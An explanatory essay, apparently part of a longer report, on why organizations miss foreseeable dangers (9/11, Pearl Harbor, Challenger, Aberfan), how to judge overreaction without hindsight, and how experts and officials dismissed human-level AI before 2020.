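# How governments and AI developers have responded to surprising advances in AI, from GPT-3 to December 2026

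## How organizations come to dismiss scenarios they had reason to expect

In the study of disasters and surprise attacks, a failure of imagination means not planning for an event that people could have foreseen from the available evidence, and that some did foresee. The phrase became famous through the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001. In July 2004 the bipartisan 9/11 Commission reported failures of policy, capabilities and management across the American government, but concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination."

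Researchers had by then spent decades studying why organizations dismiss scenarios they had reason to expect, in cases as different as a naval base and a Welsh coal tip. Their explanations apply to governments and companies generally, and advances in artificial intelligence have recently surprised both several times. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions or produce computer code. In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. Several more capability jumps followed. A capability jump occurs when an AI system does markedly more than most informed people expected at that date. Governments and frontier developers had to respond to these jumps. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most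 capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### An attack that officials had imagined

The 9/11 Commission's own evidence fits poorly with its finding of a failure of imagination. In the chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the commissioners wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", and they listed the people who had imagined it. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism policy at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials told Clarke that they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and that no mechanism existed for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

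In August 1999 the security intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the hijacking threat from Osama bin Laden and named a suicide operation as one of a few principal scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely because the hijackers would have no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered including an attack on the Pentagon by a hijacked airliner from overseas in an exercise that was mainly about a war in Korea. They dropped the idea because they considered it unrealistic and a distraction from the war.

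The FAA paper is the most instructive of these. Its analysts considered the scenario, but their sensible reasoning from what past hijackers had wanted led them to the wrong conclusion. Even Clarke underestimated how many people would die. A week before the attacks, which killed thousands, he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asking her to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans.

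So the commissioners meant more by imagination than having the idea. They meant giving it weight, working out what would follow from it and changing something as a result. Their remedy was to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" the work, and they thought that a method already existed. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed a procedure for avoiding surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind, and the 9/11 Commission boiled it down to four steps:

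1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify the telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where that is feasible.
4. Adopt defenses against the worst possibilities, or at least arrange for earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center took none of the four steps for aircraft, and the commissioners concluded that the methods "were not really tried". Had the center taken the first step, it would soon have seen that the plotters' hardest problem was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet, which made flight training a sign to watch for. An FBI report of July 2001 about possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona would then have reached people who were looking for that sign. So would news of the arrest in August of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota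 flight school. The CIA's leaders were told about Moussaoui in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warning system.

This argument is persuasive up to a point, but the procedure is much easier to run when you already know which weapon to start from. Officials in 1999 would have had to run it for trucks, boats, nerve gas and much else. Clarke himself testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many.

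*Bureaucracy, Imagination and U.S. Domestic Security Policy* (Bougen and O'Malley, 2009) argues that when bureaucracies imagine scenarios, they have to produce data and working technology so that the officials who set policy will not dismiss the scenarios as fantasy. Its example is Total Information Awareness, a program of the Pentagon's research agency that dates from 2002. The program's mission statement began with the verb "imagine" and went on to the development of information technologies for preempting attacks. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after an outcry over privacy. Requiring data and working technology is sensible, but a scenario without precedent will have trouble meeting that requirement.

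### Warnings among other warnings

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation for a missed warning in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which reconstructs the months before December 7, 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic traffic, and by the end of November officials in Washington knew that an attack was coming. They did not know where, though most expected it in Southeast Asia. Some intercepts showed Japanese interest in the harbor in Hawaii, but others showed interest in other ports.

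Wohlstetter borrowed two terms from communications engineering. Signals are the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the rest. In her account, roughly, people miss signals because many reports fit several explanations. A reader who already believes one of them, from experience or because of his office's job, takes each report as a little more support for it, and his belief grows firmer. On November 27, General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, received a warning of possible hostilities. He thought the danger was sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them. Japanese pilots later found them parked that way. History News Network quotes Wohlstetter as saying that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations", and they looked wrong only afterwards.

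If the problem lies in sorting information, collecting more of it may make the problem worse. In a comparison with Pearl Harbor, the Hoover Institution says that by the summer of 2001 American agencies had intercepted thirty-three communications that suggested a possible imminent attack. It cautions against reading such evidence apart from everything else that officials had in front of them. The specific threats in that period pointed overseas, and the government took precautions there. Clarke estimated that there were tens of thousands of terrorist warnings in total, and probably hundreds of thousands.

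The economist Thomas Schelling argued in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that planners also confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A contingency they have not thought seriously about looks strange to them, so they assume it is unlikely and see no reason to think seriously about it. Schelling had worked in the Bureau of the Budget, on the Marshall Plan and in the White House, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) credits that experience for his understanding of how planners keep to familiar paths. The NORAD exercise closely fits this circular reasoning. Its planners rejected the Pentagon crash scenario as unrealistic and so gave up their one chance to test that judgment.

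### How a danger becomes ordinary

Unlike Pearl Harbor, many disasters involve no enemy hiding its plans, and the evidence is openly available for years. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied such disasters through public inquiry reports. His 1976 article *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* drew on three of these reports. The best known concerned Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal-mining waste slid down a hillside onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children.

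Turner called the time before a disaster its incubation period. An organization starts with beliefs about its hazards and precautions that match them. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate, but nobody revises the beliefs. Turner found several reasons for this. People share assumptions about what counts as dangerous. The information is spread over several bodies, none of which has enough of it to be alarmed. Officials discount complaints from outsiders, who they assume do not understand the work. One such complaint was a 1963 letter from the local council's engineer to the National Coal Board about the danger to the Aberfan school. And a "decoy", a real but different problem, takes up people's attention and leaves them feeling that they have dealt with the matter.

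In American aviation security, concern about bombs drew attention away from suicide hijackings. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Gore. The commission consulted experts inside and outside government and concentrated on bombs placed aboard aircraft. Its report criticized lax passenger screening but did not mention suicide hijackings. Intelligence estimates of the period also lagged behind events. In 1995 analysts warned of attacks inside the United States by loose groupings of individuals, which the 9/11 Commission considered an excellent summary of what was known at the time. New information in 1996 and 1997 showed that bin Laden led his own organization, but the 1997 update gave him three sentences in six pages and did not mention al Qaeda. The intelligence agencies produced no other national estimate on terrorism before the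 September 11 attacks.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 with seven astronauts aboard. The people involved had known about the risk, discussed it at length and accepted it. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the ring still had a margin of safety and a backup behind it, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When engineers later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and it was only slightly worse.

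Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers found the data behind the advice weak, Thiokol's own managers withdrew the objection, and the launch went ahead. After years in the archives, Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, which by then allowed for the kind of O-ring damage seen over several years. She rejected the usual explanation that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Her account is more worrying because an auditor checking for compliance would have found that the rules were mostly being followed.

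In *How do strategic surprises happen?*, Silberzahn (2023) argues that an organization's identity and culture determine what will surprise it. The CIA was created in 1947 to prevent another Pearl Harbor, and Silberzahn counts at least four major failures at that task: the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the Soviet collapse and September 11. The argument is hard to refute, since almost any surprise can be traced to the culture of the organization it surprised. It is more useful when someone can say beforehand which events an organization's culture will lead it to miss.

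### Knowing and still not acting

*Predictable Surprises* (2004), by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who both taught at Harvard Business School, examines events that surprise leaders who had what they needed to anticipate them. Its main cases are airline security before 2001 and the conflicts of interest among auditors that preceded the collapse of Enron. Leaders may fail to recognize a threat, recognize it but rank it too low, or rank it properly but fail to mobilize people, money and authority. The costs of prevention are immediate and often fall on a small group with good lobbyists, such as the airlines or the accounting firms. The benefits come later, if at all, and are hard to see because nobody can point to a disaster that was prevented.

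All three breakdowns appear in the record of the late 1990s, and the failure to rank the threat high enough looks like the worst. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the commissioners that they had understood bin Laden was a danger. But al Qaeda had killed fewer than fifty Americans, and the effort against it was orders of magnitude smaller than the modest effort to contain Serbia. As far as the commissioners could tell, no American polling organization asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Mobilization failed as well. When Clarke tried to put together an air defense plan for the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, the Defense Department declined to contribute and he had to borrow resources from the Treasury Department. A review after the millennium terrorist alerts drew senior officials' attention to border security, but it brought no significant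 improvement before Clinton left office.

People who raise a strange scenario also have their own interests to consider. A wrong forecast can be a miss, where a real danger draws no response, or a false alarm, where people respond to a danger that was not there. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Betts (1978) repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, and he denied them each time. "I was only wrong twice," he reportedly said. He was right in nearly every year, which is an excellent forecasting record, but he missed both world wars.

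Betts also gives a real case. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did in October, but no attack came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that after this he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues. An analyst can look like an alarmist even after a good warning, if the attacker calls off his plan because he has lost surprise. There is little evidence of how often people stay silent to protect their careers. Betts took the Elazar story in part from a private communication, and people who keep quiet for this reason leave few documents.

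In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how American newspapers responded to the internet, Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, found that a strong sense of threat led newspapers to invest in the web but made them less willing to change how they worked. He called the failure to invest "resource rigidity" and the failure to change working practices despite investing "routine rigidity". Executives who saw the internet as a danger to the business committed funds, sometimes large ones. They also centralized decisions, cut back on experiments and relied on what they already knew how to do, and their websites ended up reproducing the printed paper. The ventures that avoided this had usually brought in outsiders and separated from the parent newspaper, after which their managers began to treat the web as an opportunity.

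Gilbert's sample was small and came from one industry, but his distinction is a useful warning against mistaking higher spending for a response. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote that the CIA quadrupled its counterterrorism spending over the 1990s while the overall intelligence budget fell by a tenth (cited in Petersen 2017, *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*). The 9/11 Commission found that over roughly the same years, the government tried to counter terrorism with the capabilities it had used at the end of the Cold War. A new branch of about ten analysts was created in July 2001 for strategic analysis of al Qaeda. Insiders regarded it as a major bureaucratic victory, but its chief did not start work until September 10, the day before the attacks.

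### Whether "imagination" is the right word

A number of critics think that the commissioners' diagnosis, a "failure of imagination," excused a lot without explaining much. The bluntest was Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, whose case Petersen, a CIA officer for more than thirty-five years, sets out. Posner denied that imagination had failed at all. He called the plot grotesque and unprecedented, and pointed out that no American airliner had been successfully hijacked anywhere in the world since 1986. Surprise attacks, he argued, work best when the attacker is weak and seems unlikely to succeed, because the victim then has good reason to discount them. He thought the commissioners preferred a diffuse diagnosis because they had insisted on a unanimous report and could get one only by seeming to blame the Clinton and Bush administrations equally.

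Falkenrath (2004), a former deputy homeland security adviser to President Bush, made a related complaint in his review, *The 9/11 Commission Report*. He admired the history in the Commission's first nine chapters, but found that its discussion of imagination, policy, capabilities and management neither identified the responsible officials nor explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks. He also found that the recommendations did not follow from the history. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Long and Rovner, 2005) criticized the Commission's approach to intelligence reform as theoretically shallow.

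Other critics blamed a failure to reform the agencies. Zegart (2005) argues in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* that policymakers knew about the terrorist threat and had been urgently told by several commissions that the agencies had to change. They could not get the reforms through because of the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. Zegart's book *Spying Blind* counts eleven opportunities that the CIA missed and twelve that the FBI missed. A lack of imagination does not explain lapses such as forgetting to put a known terrorist on a watchlist.

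A third possible explanation is that organizations give priority to other threats. Until September 11 the Bush administration's first national security priority was missile defense, with a budget of $8 billion a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). Work against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction had received $1.7 billion the year before. The administration had imagined both catastrophes and chose to spend more on missile defense. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a short testimony to Congress, accepts the call for more imagination and also calls for good judgment, common sense and a proper allocation of resources.

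Betts had gone further than any of them, twenty-six years before the Commission reported. Leaders "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", he wrote, and the major failures come more from the psychology of leaders than from analysts who overlook the facts. He also doubted institutional remedies such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, because busy leaders have no time for some of them and the rest create new problems while solving old ones. His doubts apply directly to the proposal to bureaucratize imagination, since an office that must produce alarming scenarios will produce them every month, and its readers will learn to skim them. *Intelligence failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) takes an organizational approach to both September 11 and the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. Together, the two cases show that the same agencies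 can miss a real danger and report a nonexistent one within two years.

The Commission's finding holds up better for small decisions than for large ones. A fuller picture of the attack would probably not, by itself, have changed the large decisions. Clarke conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented September 11 even if the new administration had accepted it at once, and Posner thought that politics and logistics had ruled out the military options, however inventive. But the commissioners argued that any serious look at a suicide hijacking could have suggested stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists and different instructions for aircrews, all much smaller steps than a war in Afghanistan. Nobody took that look, because no office was responsible for turning written scenarios into precautions. Imagination and priority are also harder to separate than the critics allow. Officials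 who pictured hundreds of deaths thought an invasion disproportionate, and it would have been a disproportionate response to an attack of that size.

Parker and Stern (2002), in *Blindsided?*, had the better instinct. Writing a year after the attacks, they refused to settle on one cause and sorted the possible sources of failure into psychological, organizational and political ones. "Failure of imagination" is serviceable as the name of the result. The causes need names of their own, and each of them ought to leave traces in the files and conduct of a government or a frontier developer:

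- Too many warnings. The right one is on record, and nobody had a way to rank it above the rest.
- The strange taken for the unlikely. People set a scenario aside because it has no precedent, without estimating its probability.
- A decoy. A familiar danger gets the meetings and the money while a less familiar one grows.
- Scattered knowledge. Several offices or companies each hold a piece, and insiders wave away the outsiders who complain.
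- A sliding standard. Something crosses a line, no harm follows, and people redraw the line around it.
- A low rank. Leaders say that they understand the danger, and their budgets and calendars show other priorities.
- No one in charge of acting. Officials agree that the danger is serious, and none of them has the authority or the money to do anything about it.
- A price for speaking up. Those who gave a false alarm lose influence, and those who missed a real danger keep theirs.
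- New money in old routines. Alarm brings spending, and the spending goes to what the organization already did.

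## Overreaction, and how to judge a response without hindsight

Most of these causes lead an organization to do too little, but organizations also do too much. An overreaction is a response that is too large given what people knew at the time and the drawbacks of acting, and an underreaction is too small by the same standard. The standard is hard to apply because anyone looking back already knows whether the disaster came.

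### Why governments lurch

Scholars of public policy have tended to treat overreaction and underreaction as accidents, in which officials misjudge a problem or events lead them to do more than they intended. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that elected leaders also do too much or too little on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. They may overreact to pander to public opinion, or to stake out an extreme position in a field where it is easy to claim credit. They may underreact to avoid blame, which can lead to deliberate overreaction later, presumably because they then need to be seen acting. Maor's account is hard to test, since a leader who overreacts for votes will give the same public reasons as one who is honestly frightened.

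Maor adds that disproportionate policies sometimes work. One example is an old doctrine of central banking, set out by the English journalist Walter Bagehot in 1873, which says that central banks should lend freely in a panic, at a high rate and on good collateral. Nobody can value collateral properly during a panic, so a central bank that follows the rule is likely to lend too much. In 2008, within a month of the failure of Lehman Brothers, Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the American financial system. It cut the sum to $475 billion in 2010, after the banks had steadied. It is doubtful that this was an overreaction. If the size of the sum stopped the panic, a smaller sum would have prevented less of the loss, and the large one was proportionate.

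Governments can also change policy abruptly without any such calculation. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that a government's attention to an issue stays steady for a long time and then suddenly jumps, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Their article *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) explains it by "disproportionate information processing". Roughly, officials can attend to only a few subjects at once, so information about the others accumulates without effect. When something finally draws their attention to a neglected subject, they respond to everything that has accumulated. Maor and Tosun, in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, an outline for a conference panel, conclude that policy will swing between underreaction and overreaction.

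Friction and cascading could each produce these jumps. With friction, rules, full agendas and opposing interests hold a subject back until the pressure is strong enough to overcome them. With cascading, politicians and journalists take up a subject because others have. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, looked for both in Belgian parliamentary questions and media coverage from the 1990s, and found that each contributed independently. Other researchers compare policymakers to a thermostat and expect more proportionate responses, and the disagreement is unresolved. But if Jones and Baumgartner are right, the size of a sudden response is poor evidence of the size of the event that caused it, because a modest event after years of neglect can prompt more activity than a grave one in a field that officials have followed all along.

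An organization that feels threatened may also respond narrowly. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations respond to threats to their vital interests in much the same way. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push them toward whatever they have practiced most. The threatened newspapers in Gilbert's study fit this pattern well.

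Staw and his coauthors built the argument from existing research and collected no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still asked researchers to clarify which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, accepts that habits can serve well but finds that they often fail against large, new and unforeseen threats. A government that falls back on habit in such a case can overreact in some ways while doing too little in others.

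### What people think they would have known

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) provides the classic evidence on how people judge past decisions. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Each of four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence stating that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so three of these groups received false information.

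Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. This was the largest of twenty-four such differences, but the reported outcome seemed more probable in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and false reports had this effect as well as true ones. The reported outcome also affected which facts the students considered relevant. Those who had read of a British victory thought it much more relevant that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

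Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it. The shift shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In his last experiment, which comes closest to the work of a commission of inquiry, he asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome thought it had looked more probable to the others too, by 8.7 points.

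Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change an estimate. In Fischhoff's example, a judge knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. The judge should now put the Gurkhas' chances of winning such a war above one half. The mistake is to believe that one would have given that estimate before hearing of the latest victory.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a fairly large difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The original figures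 may well be too high for short stories in which the reader has no stake. But Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and the courts. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

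In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias on a decision about precautions. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. Some acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge each winter, in case ice or debris caused a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The others acted as jurors after such a flood and decided whether the city should have hired the operator. Both groups had the same rule: the operator was worth hiring if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. Only 24 percent of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors held the city responsible for not doing so. About half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes,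 but they were just as likely to hold the city responsible.

Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the committee members may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate the risk of something that hasn't happened yet. Either way, most people judging after the flood condemned a decision that an even larger majority had approved beforehand, on nearly identical evidence. Hindsight is equally unfair to people who gave a sound warning when no disaster followed. The best protection is to work from dated forecasts, memos, budgets and objections that people wrote before they knew the outcome.

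### The yardstick

Kamin and Rachlinski took their rule from Learned Hand, an American judge. Hand wrote in 1947 that liability for an accident depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Most measures against a large danger remove only part of it, so a general yardstick needs one more term. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

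where *p* is the probability of the loss as people judged it at the time, *L* is the size of the loss, *e* is the share of the loss that the measure prevents, and *C* is what the measure costs.

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A measure that cuts the expected loss by a tenth is worth up to $100 million a year. A government that rejects the measure at $20 million a year underreacts, even if the disaster never comes, and one that pays $2 billion a year for it overreacts, even if the disaster comes the next spring and the measure helps.

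*C* includes more than government spending. *Incomplete assessments*, an article on how to judge policy during the Covid-19 pandemic, proposes weighing the intensity, timing and scope of a response against the scale of the problem, the evidence available and the policy's broader consequences, including the harm it does. For a rule that slows down AI, those consequences would include delays to medicines and other benefits. *e* deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. People argue for years about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, but a measure that would not prevent the disaster is a waste however likely the disaster is.

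### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a decision as if it were made only once. In practice, a government can let a temporary rule lapse if it proves mistaken, whereas a dismantled industry may not come back, so there is reason to wait before taking a measure that can't be reversed. Some harms are also permanent, which is a reason to act early to prevent them, and counting only the first year's losses understates them.

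In the example, each year of delay gives up $100 million of expected protection. Waiting is worth that loss only if the government expects to learn something that could change its decision, and if the measure will still work later. The need for more research is a good reason to delay when somebody has funded the research and set a date for the answer.

The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, whatever harm it does to others. With the same 1-in-1,000 chance, it would count a loss one-twentieth as large and pay only $5 million a year for a measure worth $100 million to society as a whole. Officials who get the credit for a rule and bear none of its cost have the opposite incentive and will require too much protection.

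Even a well-judged measure will usually look like a false alarm. At annual odds of 1 in 1,000, nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and each quiet year makes the next warning easier to dismiss, as the Israeli chief of staff found in October 1973 after his alert in May. A full account would include the damage to later warnings in *C*, but there is no good way to measure it. People who give warnings can limit the damage by stating the odds, because a quiet year does not contradict somebody who said that the chance was 1 in 1,000.

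### When estimates differ a thousandfold

A new technology has no record of past losses from which to calculate *p*, and informed people can disagree about it by several orders of magnitude, as they did about the risk of human extinction when governments took it up in 2023. It then helps to calculate the break-even probability, *C* divided by *L* × *e*, above which a measure is worth its cost. Suppose that estimates of *p* run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, that the loss is again $1 trillion, and that each measure prevents a tenth of it.

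| Cost per year | Break-even probability | Who should favor the measure |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Everyone in the dispute |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | Those with estimates above 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 | Nobody in the dispute |

The disagreement about *p* matters only for the $100 million measure. A government can reject that measure and adopt the cheaper one without deciding who is right.

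For anything in between, somebody has to choose a probability, and the result depends heavily on how they average the estimates. The ordinary average of the two extreme estimates is about 1 in 200, which would justify spending $500 million a year. The geometric mean, which averages their orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200 and would justify $32 million. The ordinary average is correct for an expected loss if people really find both estimates equally credible. But the higher estimate then almost entirely determines the result, so anyone can raise the budget by giving a higher one.

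*Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI governance by Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, advises policymakers to avoid "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. The advice is sound when a probability rests only on assertion, but it doesn't justify ignoring a 1 in 100 chance. Engineers routinely plan for hundred-year floods, which have that chance of happening in any given year.

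The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that lack of proof is no excuse for delaying protection, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about *p*. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, which starts from the report of Sweden's Corona Commission, shows that versions of the principle differ on how much protection they require. The version in the Wingspread Statement doesn't require precautions to be proportionate, so it sets no upper limit on their cost. The European Commission does require this, and people who disagree about *p* will also disagree about which precautions are proportionate.

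Often the best way to spend money is on learning more about the risk. Suppose a measure costs $300 million a year and prevents a tenth of the $1 trillion loss, and the yearly chance of that loss, *p*, is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Adopting the measure without knowing which is true yields an average net gain of about $200 million a year. If a study revealed the true figure first, the government could adopt the measure only where it saves $1 billion, and the average net gain would rise to $350 million. The study is therefore worth up to $150 million in the first year alone. Real studies are worth less because they leave some uncertainty, and they are worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Before the study starts, the people in the dispute should write down which results would make them act and which would make them stop.

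## Before 2020: human-level AI as a fringe subject

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Before 2020, most governments and AI researchers thought it was too far off to plan for. A minority disagreed, and researchers surveyed in the 2010s saw a substantial chance of human-level AI within decades.

### Why caution looked reasonable

In 1955 four American researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, on the premise that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, predicted that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade. The White House's National Science and Technology Council noted in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it took forty years. Early forecasts about automatic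 translation were also far too optimistic.

Funders lost patience with AI more than once. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing assessment of the field for Britain's science research council, and British support shrank. American military funders cut back in the same decade. Funding rose in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and fell again when the products disappointed. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

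Experts' expectations fell too. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collected several old polls. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and the largest group chose more than fifty years. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. At an anniversary conference at Dartmouth in 2006, 41 percent of respondents said a machine that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence was more than fifty years away, and another 41 percent answered "never".

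This history gave people reason to discount new predictions. The council cited a review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next twenty years. But that record mainly shows that nobody knew how to predict when general AI would arrive, which is weak evidence that it was still far off in 2016.

The winters also gave researchers a reason to keep their distance from anyone who talked about AGI. When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery warned that exaggerated beliefs lead to disappointment, then to a backlash against research. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for their questionnaire because the phrase "artificial general intelligence" would associate them with a particular camp. It is harder to document how much talking about AGI hurt individual researchers,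 or how much raising odd scenarios hurts officials.

### Two reports and a remark about Mars

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts convened by Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". They explained that each application of AI took years of specialized research and its own careful construction. They were more worried that fear would slow AI down or drive it underground. They also erred in the other direction, expecting self-driving transport to be commonplace soon.

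The White House report followed in October. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified, dealing with present safety and security problems and funding some research on longer-term ones.

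This argument is better than it may look because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. It works well for safety research, which is useful whether or not general AI comes early, but badly for anything that is useful only if it does, such as a plan for how the government would respond if it learned that a company was close to building general AI.

The council did recommend watching for milestones, in America and abroad, and asked industry to keep the government informed. Researchers had suggested some signs that general AI might be approaching, including "transfer learning", in which a system uses what it learned from one task to help with others. President Obama also told *Wired* that there was some prudence in looking for benchmarks. He thought that if general AI was three to five decades away, later generations would see it coming and could work out what to do.

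The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on the danger of evil AI for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He thought it might take hundreds or thousands of years before any AI turned evil.

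Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, the day after a program from Google DeepMind won its first game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng didn't object to people forming committees on the subject, but said, "I don't want to be on it". He used the comparison again a year later, and complained that hype about evil AI was distracting people from the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

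The comparison with Mars assumes that the danger will grow slowly and visibly, as a population does, so people can safely wait until it appears. Ng also tended to treat the question as one about sentience, but a system can do harm without being sentient. His more serious point was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took a milder position. According to the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he agreed that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, and thought people should talk about them but not act yet.

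### Stated odds and actual plans

People surveyed in this period gave much earlier dates than Ng did. Müller and Bostrom received answers from 170 people in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) objected that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 came from a list of the most cited AI researchers. The objection is fair, but the median answer among those 29 was 2050, only ten years later.

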